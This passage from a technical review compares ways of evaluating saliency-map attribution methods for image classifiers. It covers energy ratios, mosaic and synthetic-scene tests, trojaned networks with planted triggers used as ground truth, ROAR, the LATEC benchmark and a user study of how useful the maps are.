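RISE comes last here, although it did well on the deletion and insertion tests that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with it. This is probably because it scores each pixel by averaging the model's output over masked copies of the image, so even a useless background pixel gets a positive score. Adding the same amount to every score keeps the pixels in the same order but moves the energy ratio towards chance. In the six-pixel example, adding 1 to each score lowers the ratio from 0.70 to 0.63. Subtracting each RISE map's lowest score from all its scores might therefore improve the method's result considerably.

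The chance level matters even more for small objects. For objects that fill less than 10% of the picture, Raatikainen and Rahtu report average ratios between 3.7% and 13.8%, depending on the method and the network. These are much lower than Score-CAM's 63.7%, but a uniform map would also score less than 10%, apart from a small increase from the widened outlines. A ratio of 4% could be above or below chance, depending on the average size of the objects.

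#### Negative scores

The formula gives a share only if no score is negative. Suppose a map has scores of 5 and −1 inside the box and 2 and −4 outside. The tester can treat the minus signs in different ways:

| Scores used | Calculation | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 4/2 | 2.00 |
| Positive only | 5/7 | 0.71 |
| Absolute values | 6/12 | 0.50 |

Signed scores can produce a "share" of 200%, because positive and negative scores cancel in the total. *READ* counts only positive attribution, while *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) uses absolute values in its formula for the energy-based pointing game. The choice doesn't affect Grad-CAM maps, whose negative values have already been set to zero, but it does affect integrated gradients and other methods with signed scores. Positive scores are better for measuring what supported the class, and absolute values for measuring what affected the output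 in either direction.

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) adds the positive percentage, which measures the signs of the scores. It divides the positive attribution inside the box by the sum of the absolute scores inside the box, which gives 5/6, or 0.83, in the example. Attribution outside the box doesn't affect it, so a map could score 100% while placing nearly all its attribution on the background.

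### A low ratio has two possible causes

A box around an object shows where a person would expect to find the evidence. A low ratio therefore doesn't show whether the attribution method is bad or the model uses the background, as the classifier that recognised boats by the water did.

The ratio can still be useful for studying a model if there is separate evidence that the attributions are faithful. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used it this way before Score-CAM existed. They compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC, one based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises many small patches of the image statistically, and the other a deep neural network. They computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation and divided the average relevance of a pixel outside the box by the average relevance of a pixel inside it:

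$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|B_{\mathrm{out}}|}\sum_{i\in B_{\mathrm{out}}}\phi_i}{\frac{1}{|B_{\mathrm{in}}|}\sum_{i\in B_{\mathrm{in}}}\phi_i}$$

If the scores are not negative and the box covers a share $q$ of the picture, this is the energy ratio with a correction for area:

$$\mu = \frac{q\,(1-E)}{(1-q)\,E}$$

A uniform map now scores 1 whatever the size of the box. In the six-pixel example, $q$ is 0.5 and $E$ is 0.70, so $\mu$ is 0.43. A high $\mu$ is a sign that the classifier uses a lot of context, not that the map is bad.

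Bach and colleagues first checked the maps for the Fisher vector classifier by altering the image in order of relevance. The classifier's score fell faster than with a random order. They then found that this classifier generally used more context than the neural network. Its use of context was especially high for boats and aeroplanes, where the water or sky helps, and for indoor objects such as chairs, sofas and dining tables. It used little context for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, which all appear in similar streets, so the street doesn't help tell them apart.

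The two classifiers had fairly similar average precisions for boats, 70.88% and 77.20%, so the scores gave no sign that one relied mainly on the water and the other on the boat.

The ratio is less informative about which features inside the box a classifier uses. For sheep, the Fisher vector classifier seemed to use little context, but its maps showed that it relied on the texture of the wool, while the neural network relied on the animal's outline. The neural network scored 74.04% at recognising sheep, against 49.58% for the Fisher vector classifier. A box also contains some background. Bach and colleagues point out that this is a problem for slim objects at an angle, such as an aeroplane taking off.

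*Lost in Context* describes its two shares as showing how important the object and the context are to a particular model and a particular attribution method. This is accurate, but the shares are difficult to interpret because each is a single number that reflects both the model and the method.

A high ratio can be misleading too. A map whose only bright pixel is somewhere in the box gets a ratio of 1, which *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* describes as perfect alignment between the map and the box. The ratio doesn't require the map to cover the region. This is arguably a good property, since a network may recognise a dog by its face alone.

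Wang and colleagues observed that Score-CAM can locate objects well even when the network classifies badly. They compare a map from a VGG-16 with 22.0% accuracy to one from the same network after fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 90.1%. The second map is more focused, but the first already highlights the object. The late layers of an ImageNet network probably respond to objects in general, so a method that builds its maps from those layers can get a good energy ratio without showing much about how the network classifies an image.

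### Mosaics and disconnected grids

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by constructing inputs in which they know more about where the evidence is. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) builds on Focus, a score by Arias-Duart and colleagues that uses mosaics of four photographs, two showing the target class and two showing other classes. The tester computes an attribution for the target class over the whole mosaic, and Focus is the share of the positive attribution that falls on the two target photographs. The four photographs are the same size, so a uniform map scores 0.5.

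The region here is a whole photograph, so much of the objection about boxes does not apply. If a classifier recognises ships from the sea around them, attribution on the sea counts as correct. An edge detector would mark edges in all four photographs and score close to chance.

Focus still assumes that the evidence for a class is mainly in the photographs of that class. This is reasonable for a tabby cat and a sports car, which appear together in one of Fresz and colleagues' mosaics. Another mosaic combines Bernese mountain dogs with Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which look alike. A photograph of the wrong breed could raise the score for the target class, and a faithful map would get a lower Focus value for showing this. The mosaic as a whole also differs from the single photographs the classifier was trained on, although each photograph in it comes from the training data and has the usual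 size.

Fresz and colleagues extend Focus to negative scores, by treating the attribution as a set of right and wrong classifications. Positive attribution on a target photograph is a true positive, and on another photograph it is a false positive. Negative attribution on a target photograph is a false negative, and on another photograph it is a true negative. Writing $tp$, $fp$, $fn$ and $tn$ for the total size of the scores of each kind, they get the usual measures for classifiers, including

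$$\mathrm{precision}=\frac{tp}{tp+fp},\qquad \mathrm{sensitivity}=\frac{tp}{tp+fn},\qquad \mathrm{specificity}=\frac{tn}{tn+fp}$$

Precision is the original Focus score. If $tp$ is 6, $fp$ is 2, $fn$ is 4 and $tn$ is 2, precision is 0.75, which looks good, but sensitivity is only 0.60, because much of the attribution on the target photographs is negative, and specificity is 0.50. The extra measures are available only for methods that produce negative scores, which in the study are integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, SHAP and B-cos, a kind of network with explanations built into its design. The extension also assumes that negative evidence belongs on the other photographs. This is less obvious than the assumption about positive evidence, because a ship photographed at an odd angle may well contain features that count against "ship".

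Rao, Böhle and Schiele designed a test in which the assumption about positive evidence holds. According to Fresz and colleagues, each class appears at most once in the grid, and the network has a separate output head for each photograph that receives information only from that photograph. The other photographs cannot influence that head's output, so any attribution on them is wrong. With four photographs, a uniform map would score 0.25.

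Separating the heads removes the doubt about whether the model used the background of another photograph, but the test doesn't show whether a method finds the right pixels within the connected photograph. A map that marked the sky above a ship would get the maximum score even if the head relied only on the hull. The separation also changes the network, so the test evaluates the attribution method on a modified model rather than the one people use.

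### Synthetic scenes

Computer-generated scenes let the tester control smaller regions. In CLEVR-XAI, a model answers questions about simple objects in such a scene, and the software that draws the scene records where the relevant objects are. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of attribution that falls on those objects.

Domeniconi and colleagues built a set of pictures with one of six shapes in each: a circle, a square or a triangle, either filled or empty. The shapes vary at random in colour, size, angle and position, and some are very small. The backgrounds are crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes use the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test pictures have different backgrounds from the training pictures. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have identified the classes from the shapes.

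Domeniconi and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that any attribution on the background is definitely an error. A model can use a feature that carries no information about the label, as in the three-feature example where one input cancelled a nuisance in another. Similarly, a network might need the background pixels next to a shape to find its edge. These pixels don't reveal the class by themselves, but changing them could change the output. Widening the region a little, as Raatikainen and Rahtu do, would allow for this.

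They didn't use an energy ratio to compare a map $\phi$ with the true region $g$, which is 1 on the shape and 0 elsewhere. They used the cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(\phi,g)=\frac{\sum_i \phi_i g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \phi_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity also penalises a map for leaving out part of the shape. If a triangle covers 100 pixels and a map marks only 10 of them, equally strongly, the energy ratio is 1 and the cosine similarity is 0.32. The lower score would be unfair if the network recognised triangles by their corners. The designers know that the network used the shape, but not whether it used all of it.

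To test the measures themselves, Domeniconi and colleagues computed maps with ten attribution methods on four networks and checked which measures agreed best with the cosine similarity. Average Drop, the one-step test in which the map dims the image, had the lowest correlation. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a map with a value of 0.5 at all but two pixels did about as well as real attribution methods on Average Drop and on Poppi and colleagues' combined score, which was supposed to exclude such trivial maps.

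The measure with the highest correlation was ARCC, which Domeniconi and colleagues propose in the same paper. It takes Poppi and colleagues' combination and replaces Average Drop with ROAD, which here means the gap in the model's output between removing the lowest-ranked pixels and removing the highest-ranked ones:

$$\mathrm{ARCC}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{\mathrm{coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{complexity}}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}}}$$

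Unlike ROAD, ARCC depends on the values in a map, because its coherency and complexity components do. Brightening the faint areas of the Grad-CAM++ map lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63.

They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with removable body parts. The reference score there depends partly on whether the importance assigned to each part matches the change in the model's output when that part is removed. ARCC and ROAD agreed with this reference about equally well.

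### Planted triggers

Researchers can also know what a model relies on by making it rely on a feature they have chosen. Casper and colleagues (2023) did this with trojaned networks, which give a particular answer whenever a pattern called the trigger appears in the picture. When the trigger produces that answer, a good attribution should highlight the trigger. Unlike tests that use mosaics or artificial shapes, this one can use ordinary photographs with the trigger added.

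They tested 16 methods from Captum, a widely used software library, and measured the average absolute difference between each map and the true region, which was marked as 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. They compared the methods with an edge detector and a blank map of zeros. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except occlusion nearly always did worse than the blank map. Occlusion, a simple 2013 method by Zeiler and Fergus, covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how the output changes.

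Losing to a blank map sounds like complete failure, but the measure makes it a demanding comparison. For a map with values between 0 and 1, let $S_{\mathrm{in}}$ be the total attribution on the trigger and $S_{\mathrm{out}}$ the total elsewhere. With $|B|$ pixels in the trigger, the total error of the map is

$$|B| - S_{\mathrm{in}} + S_{\mathrm{out}}$$

and the error of the blank map is $|B|$. The map wins only if $S_{\mathrm{in}}$ is larger than $S_{\mathrm{out}}$, which means that its energy ratio is above 0.5. Suppose a trigger covers 2% of a picture, and a map gives it the highest possible score of 1 and everything else 0.05. Anyone would notice the trigger at once. The energy ratio is 0.29, more than 14 times the chance level, yet the map loses to the blank one.

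Negative scores make it even harder for a method to win, because they count as errors wherever they fall. But a method could win by marking a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else. The result shows that most of these methods place much of their attribution outside the one feature known to determine the answer. The average difference doesn't measure whether a person could still find the trigger in the map.

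### Whether the results apply to ordinary models

Failure on a constructed case is easier to interpret than success. If a method marks a photograph that is disconnected from the output, the method is wrong however the model behaves, and there is little reason to trust it more on a model whose workings are unknown. Passing shows only that the method works when the evidence is in one place and nothing competes with it. Ordinary photographs contain many overlapping clues, and a network may combine a little evidence from each. Domeniconi and colleagues say that their pictures lack the variety of objects and textures in natural scenes, and they plan to add more object types, more complex backgrounds and objects that partly hide one another.

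The design of a constructed case can also influence which measure looks best. ARCC beat ROAD on the pictures with shapes, where the correct region is often very small, and ARCC penalizes maps that mark a large region. It had no clear advantage on the artificial birds. Domeniconi and colleagues still use ARCC to compare attribution methods on ImageNet, where the size of the relevant region is unknown.

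Results for one network may not hold for another, even on the same photographs. Raatikainen and Rahtu fine-tuned the last layer of four ImageNet networks on COCO and computed the energy ratio for each method as a percentage. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/32 and Swin-T are transformers.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/32 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 14.6 |
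| XGrad-CAM | 30.5 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 16.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 24.5 | 21.7 | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.1 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 22.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 20.4 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 13.2 |
| Layer-CAM | 20.3 | 22.3 | 30.6 | 22.5 |

Layer-CAM is last on the ResNet-50 and first on both transformers. Grad-CAM shares first place on the ResNet-50 and is second to last on Swin-T. Most of these methods compute their maps from a late layer, and the late layers of a transformer store information about position differently from those of a convolutional network. This is a more likely cause of the changes in order than differences in how much context the networks use, which could raise or lower a whole column but can't easily explain why the order changes within it. A tester who relies on a constructed case should therefore at least run it on the same kind of network as the one in use and take the attributions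 from the same layer.

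## How widely these measures are used, and what has held them back

Researchers often cite ROAR, usually run it on small datasets, and have mostly not followed its results on which attribution methods work. They use deletion and insertion tests more often. But researchers have not accepted any fixed procedure as the standard for deciding which attribution method is better.

### Citing ROAR, running it and acting on it

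Song and colleagues criticise ROAR but call it influential and widely used. They list eleven papers that adopted it to compare attribution methods and four that drew on it to develop new measures. Nine of the eleven date from 2019 to 2021, one from 2022 and one from 2025. The list is not exhaustive, and critics have some reason to present the measure they criticise as important. Still, most measures in this field have fewer than eleven adopters.

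Few ROAR studies approach the scale of Hooker and colleagues' 2,700 training runs. Mundhenk and colleagues used ImageNet in 2019, but most later studies used small images or fine-tuned a text classifier.

Deletion and insertion are the usual tests for image classifiers. Zhang and Mcmillan wrote in 2025 that evaluation had "largely converged" on these two tests, and that people often treat high scores as definitive evidence of a good explanation. They give no count, and they criticise both tests. Colin, Fel and colleagues similarly wrote in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022) that faithfulness measures had become the primary means of evaluating attribution methods, with deletion as their example.

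Even so, two papers that report an insertion score may have run different tests. Petsiuk and colleagues restored pixels onto a blurred copy of the picture, while Gevaert and colleagues restored them onto a blank background. Klein, Lüth and colleagues also used blur in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, but they set its width to 5 for ImageNet, 40 for satellite photographs and 120 for scans of the retina.

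Software for evaluating explanations is easy to find. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2023 review found 86 metrics in 17 public toolkits. ROAR does not seem to be among the usual metrics. Klein and colleagues chose only standard metrics that widely used libraries commonly implement, and their list includes pixel flipping, deletion, insertion, IROF and ROAD but not ROAR. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes eight metrics in connection with OpenXAI, the benchmark that Park and colleagues used to check GOAR. Six compare an attribution with a reference answer, two alter features and query the same model, and none retrains the model, as ROAR does.

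ROAR may be awkward to package in a software library. Gevaert and colleagues define a metric as a function that takes a trained model, one input, a class and either a finished map or an attribution method, and returns a number. A library can offer such functions for any model. ROAR also needs the training data and the training routine, and it gives one result for a whole dataset.

Energy ratios have a different practical problem: like other measures of location, they need boxes that show the correct region. Klein and colleagues left out measures of location for this reason and call them niche, but Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, has a category for them.

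ROAR's results seem to have had little effect on which attribution methods people use. Hooker and colleagues found that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than random removal, while the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random in most comparisons. In 2022, Colin and colleagues picked six representative attribution methods, which included the gradient and integrated gradients but not VarGrad or SmoothGrad-Squared. The 17 widely used methods that Klein and colleagues tested in 2024 include all three methods that did poorly in ROAR and, again, neither of the two that did well.

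In a separate experiment, Klein and colleagues added VarGrad and SmoothGrad to other methods and found no substantial improvement in faithfulness, contrary to Hooker and colleagues. The two results are not directly comparable, because Klein and colleagues did not retrain the models and adapted every method to return only positive scores.

### What papers do to evaluate explanations

Rawal and colleagues cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods. One in three of these papers evaluated its method only by anecdote, usually by showing a few examples that look right. About two-thirds went beyond examples, and one in seven of the papers ran a study with users. The survey covers many kinds of explanation, not only feature attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues date it to May 2021, so practice may have changed since.

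For their review, Dembinsky and colleagues searched the literature systematically, found 362 relevant publications and sorted the metrics in them into 41 groups according to how they work. They also list 30 earlier reviews, 23 of which focus on evaluation. They conclude that the field lacks standard protocols and agreement on which metrics are appropriate.

The reviews don't agree on what makes an explanation good, either. Dembinsky and colleagues use seven criteria, including fidelity to the model, plausibility to people and the time an explanation takes to compute. Nauta and colleagues use twelve. Klein and colleagues use three: faithfulness, robustness (whether a map stays the same when the input changes slightly) and complexity (whether the map is concise enough to understand).

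Most comparisons of attribution methods are also small. Klein and colleagues tabulate 18 earlier studies on images. Fourteen compared six or fewer distinct attribution methods, two used no quantitative metric, and none used more than four distinct metrics. Grad-CAM did well in some of these studies and badly in others. If the choice of metric can change which method ranks first, a study with one or two metrics is weak evidence of which method is best in general.

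### Whether the metrics agree

Gevaert and colleagues compared 13 metrics using 14 attribution methods and eight datasets, which ranged from 28-by-28-pixel images of digits to ImageNet. They scored maps for 256 correctly classified pictures from each dataset. For every pair of metrics, they calculated the rank correlation between the scores, averaged over the attribution methods. Most correlations were fairly low, and the researchers suggest that the metrics measure different properties of a map.

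Noise could account for some of the disagreement between metrics, because two noisy metrics will correlate weakly even if they measure the same thing. One of their metrics, Sensitivity-n, resembles Bhatt and colleagues' measure and removes 100 random groups of pixels from each picture. A large picture has so many possible groups that 100 is a tiny sample, so repeated measurements give different results. Gevaert and colleagues found that removing whole segments instead of pixels gave much more stable scores on large pictures.

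The replacement value mattered less than Tomsett and colleagues' results would suggest. On ImageNet, deletion scores using the mean colour had a correlation of 0.87 with those using blur and 0.85 with those using random values. For insertion, the correlation between scores using the mean colour and random values was only 0.54. The choice probably matters more for insertion because most of the picture consists of replacement values in the early steps, whereas Gevaert and colleagues removed at most 15% of the pixels in the deletion test to limit distribution shift.

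The best attribution method also changed with the dataset. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference picture. DeepSHAP averages this comparison over several reference pictures, which takes more computation. DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet pictures by most metrics, but it did worse on most MNIST pictures by nearly all metrics.

#### LATEC

The largest of these comparisons is LATEC, a benchmark Klein and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, 11 for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity. The methods were applied to three networks on each of nine datasets of photographs and scans, three-dimensional medical volumes, or sets of 3D points. Some methods work only with certain networks or data, which leaves 7,560 combinations of method, metric, network and dataset. The researchers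 scored 50 maps for each combination, producing 378,000 scores.

They then checked whether metrics for the same property ranked each method similarly, by testing whether the method's ranks varied significantly less than random ranks would. For faithfulness metrics on image data, the ranks passed this test in only 44% of cases on average. The figure was 100% for expected gradients, 56% for Grad-CAM, 33% for integrated gradients and 0% for occlusion.

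The metrics may still agree moderately in the other 56% of cases, because a test with only 11 ranks can easily miss moderate agreement. On the ResNet-50, a method's ranks across the faithfulness metrics had an average standard deviation of 3.35, compared with about 4.0 for random ranks from 1 to 14. The metrics therefore agree a little more than they would by chance, but much less than a user would want from 11 measures of the same property.

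The table shows how four of the metrics ranked some of the methods on image data, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). Rollout attention combines the attention weights from all layers of a transformer.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | IROF | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Expected gradients | 4 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Gradient | 9 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Guided backpropagation | 8 | 10 | 10 | 17 |
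| Grad-CAM | 12 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Score-CAM | 13 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Rollout attention | 7 | 3 | 15 | 2 |

Deletion, insertion, IROF and ROAD are all meant to measure faithfulness, and all remove features without retraining, but they do not all rank methods similarly. Across all 17 methods, the rank correlation is 0.81 between deletion and insertion, but −0.18 between deletion and ROAD and 0.04 between IROF and ROAD. The last two pairs therefore give practically unrelated rankings.

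The coarseness of the maps seems to explain much of the difference between deletion and ROAD. The six methods that ROAD ranks highest are Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and three attention-based methods, all of which produce coarse maps. The five that deletion ranks highest all score single pixels, and the six it ranks lowest are the three Grad-CAM-type methods and three that score whole patches. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that ROAD favours smooth maps, but we can't tell from the ranks alone whether ROAD overrates coarse maps or deletion underrates them.

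Settings can also affect a method's rank. LIME and Kernel SHAP, two of the methods that score patches, hide random sets of patches and fit a simple model to the resulting outputs. In LATEC, they used ten altered copies of each picture, which is far too few to estimate the importance of 196 patches. They ranked last and second to last on average for faithfulness on image data, and Klein and colleagues advise against using them on such data. Their poor results may reflect the small number of copies more than the methods themselves.

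The three complexity metrics agreed in every case, but Klein and colleagues don't trust them. The metrics treat every pixel separately and favour maps that mark few pixels, so they rate Grad-CAM's maps as complex even though the maps look simple to a person. Because metrics may share a flaw, agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

Klein and colleagues propose ranking explanation methods on many metrics, then reporting each method's average rank and how much its ranks vary. On this basis, they recommend expected gradients as a starting point and describe it as consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. It came second for faithfulness on images and fourth on medical volumes, but about the middle on sets of points, with an average rank of 8.0 out of 14. Averaging also can't correct a bias that several of the metrics share.

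The two studies seem to disagree about how far results carry over. Klein and colleagues found that rankings were mostly stable across datasets and networks, whereas Gevaert and colleagues found that they depended strongly on the dataset. Image size may explain the difference. LATEC's image datasets all contain fairly large images, and Gevaert and colleagues also saw few differences among their three datasets of large images. Results on ImageNet may therefore be a fair guide to other large photographs, but results on MNIST are probably a poor guide to large photographs of any kind.

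### Whether a better score means a more useful map

People use attributions to understand a model, so a measure would be more convincing if the methods it favoured helped them do that. Colin and colleagues tested this with 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five pictures with the network's answers and saliency maps, then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without maps. Participants had to predict the network's answer even when it was wrong.

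Some participants trained without maps. Others saw a control map that highlights eye-catching parts of a picture without using the network. A method's usefulness score is the accuracy of participants who saw its maps divided by the accuracy of those who had no maps, combined over the three rounds. A score above 1 means the maps helped.

The study had three tasks. In one, a network told huskies from wolves largely by the background. In another, a network distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which untrained people find hard. In the third, an ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

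| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

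Colin and colleagues then compared the usefulness scores with deletion scores. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful, and may have been slightly less so. On the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores.

This result is a problem for deletion, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant. The paper's introduction lists as a main contribution the finding that none of the faithfulness metrics appeared to predict usefulness, but the comparison it describes uses only deletion. There were also only six methods, and only two tasks where any of them helped. If deletion ranks maps partly by how fine-grained they are, as the LATEC results suggest, it could fail to predict usefulness because it measures faithfulness badly. Colin and colleagues did not test ROAR, so its relation to usefulness remains unknown.

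Faithful maps may also fail to help because they show only where the evidence is. A map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the network used their shape, size or colour. Colin and colleagues found that maps helped less when the regions highlighted in the two classes looked alike, and they think this explains the result for the foxes. This is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

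### Why no measure became the standard

Rieger and Hansen left ROAR out because of the computation it requires, and Zhang and colleagues ran it only on small pictures for the same reason. LATEC has 378 combinations of attribution method, network and dataset, so running ROAR on all of them, with five levels of removal and five runs each, would take 9,450 training runs. Klein and colleagues trained only 24 networks for the study.

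The computation required explains why people avoid retraining, but deletion tests and energy ratios take little computation and still have no standard versions. User studies can also be fairly cheap. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one more method at about $50 per task, yet only one in seven of the papers that Nauta and colleagues surveyed included a user study.

Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because they doubted its validity, not because of the computation it requires. They distinguish attributions that describe a particular model from those that describe which features of the data are informative. They conclude that ROAR can assess only the second kind, because it retrains the model and is subject to mask leakage, whereas the methods in their study are meant to produce the first kind.

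It is well documented that these metrics disagree, but we can only infer that this has limited their adoption. A researcher who sees that IROF and ROAD give unrelated rankings has little reason to accept either as decisive. Disagreement also makes it easy for researchers to choose a metric that favours their method. For example, the papers that introduced RISE and Score-CAM each also introduced a test on which the method did well. People who design a method and a test together will naturally base both on the same idea of importance, so this doesn't show bad faith.

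The lack of an agreed target is probably the most important cause, because it helps to explain the disagreement. "How much did this pixel contribute?" can mean how far the output would fall without the pixel, which deletion measures; how much information the pixel carries about the label, which ROAR measures; or how much it would help a person predict the model, which Colin and colleagues' experiment measures. The reviews' lists of criteria and Gevaert and colleagues' reason for excluding ROAR are good evidence that the targets differ, but it is a judgement that this has kept a standard from emerging.

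People may also have ignored ROAR because it gave popular methods bad results. That would explain why the gradient and guided backpropagation stayed in use, but this is conjecture. Researchers had good reasons to doubt those results, since negative scores and mask leakage can both make a method look worse than it is. Comparisons also often include old methods as reference points, so their presence in a study doesn't show that anyone trusts them.

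The weak link between deletion scores and usefulness may discourage people who build tools for users from using these scores, but there is no direct evidence that it has affected which measures researchers choose.

A shift of interest towards the internal workings of language models may also have drawn attention away from saliency maps, though this too is conjecture. The shift could also have increased the need for a reliable test of attributions. Song and colleagues presented their critique at a 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. They argue that attributions are building blocks for this work, because researchers use them to find the parts of a network that carry out a task.

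### Whether the field needs a benchmark

Rawal and colleagues argue that progress on explanations will stay slow and fragmented without a shared benchmark, since such benchmarks have often driven progress in AI, as ImageNet did for image recognition. They set three requirements for one: the preferred explanation should be able to vary with the input, it should be able to vary with the model, and the score should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs.

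The existing metrics that Rawal and colleagues examine fail at least one of these. Some compare an attribution with the weights of a linear model. Suppose an attribution gives two features positive scores, with the first larger. These metrics give it the same result whether the model's weights are 0.99 and 0.01, so that the second feature hardly matters, or 0.99 and 0.98, so that it matters almost as much as the first. Metrics that alter features and query the model avoid this problem, but they rely on inputs the model was never meant to handle. Rawal and colleagues argue that such metrics favour attribution methods that alter features in a similar way.

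The proposed alternative, AXE, measures how well the top-ranked features can predict the model's output across a dataset. It resembles KAR but predicts the model's answer instead of the true label, so it comes closer to measuring the model. Redundant features remain a problem, because AXE can't show which of two identical features the model used.

Gevaert and colleagues found no generally superior metric and doubt that one benchmark could serve everyone, so they recommend that developers test attribution methods on their own model and data. The developer starts with a small pilot, drops metrics that rank the methods inconsistently from image to image, and keeps a few that don't duplicate one another. When they tried this on 64 ImageNet images, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most of the remaining metrics, but DeepSHAP won clearly on IROF and on a test of how few pixels must be removed before the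 prediction changes, so the developer would still have to decide which result matters.

This approach suits a developer choosing a method for one product. It suits research less well, because results from different metrics can't be combined across papers. Choosing metrics for their consistency is also risky, because a metric that always gives high scores to smooth maps would be very consistent, whether or not those maps identify the features the model uses.

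Casper and colleagues, who tested attribution methods with planted triggers, favour benchmarks that measure how useful an explanation is for a practical task, such as finding a fault in a network. In the same work, they also tested nine tools that generate pictures to show what a network responds to. People tried to identify each of 12 planted triggers from these pictures, choosing from a list of options. Even with the better tools, they chose the right answer less than half the time on average.

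A test like this has a correct answer, and it avoids the argument over what "contributed" means. It also shows how much methods could still improve, which a ranking doesn't. But the results may hold only for the task the benchmark uses. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, Grad-CAM was the most useful method for discovering that a network relied on the background, but it did not help significantly with the leaves and had the lowest score on the foxes.
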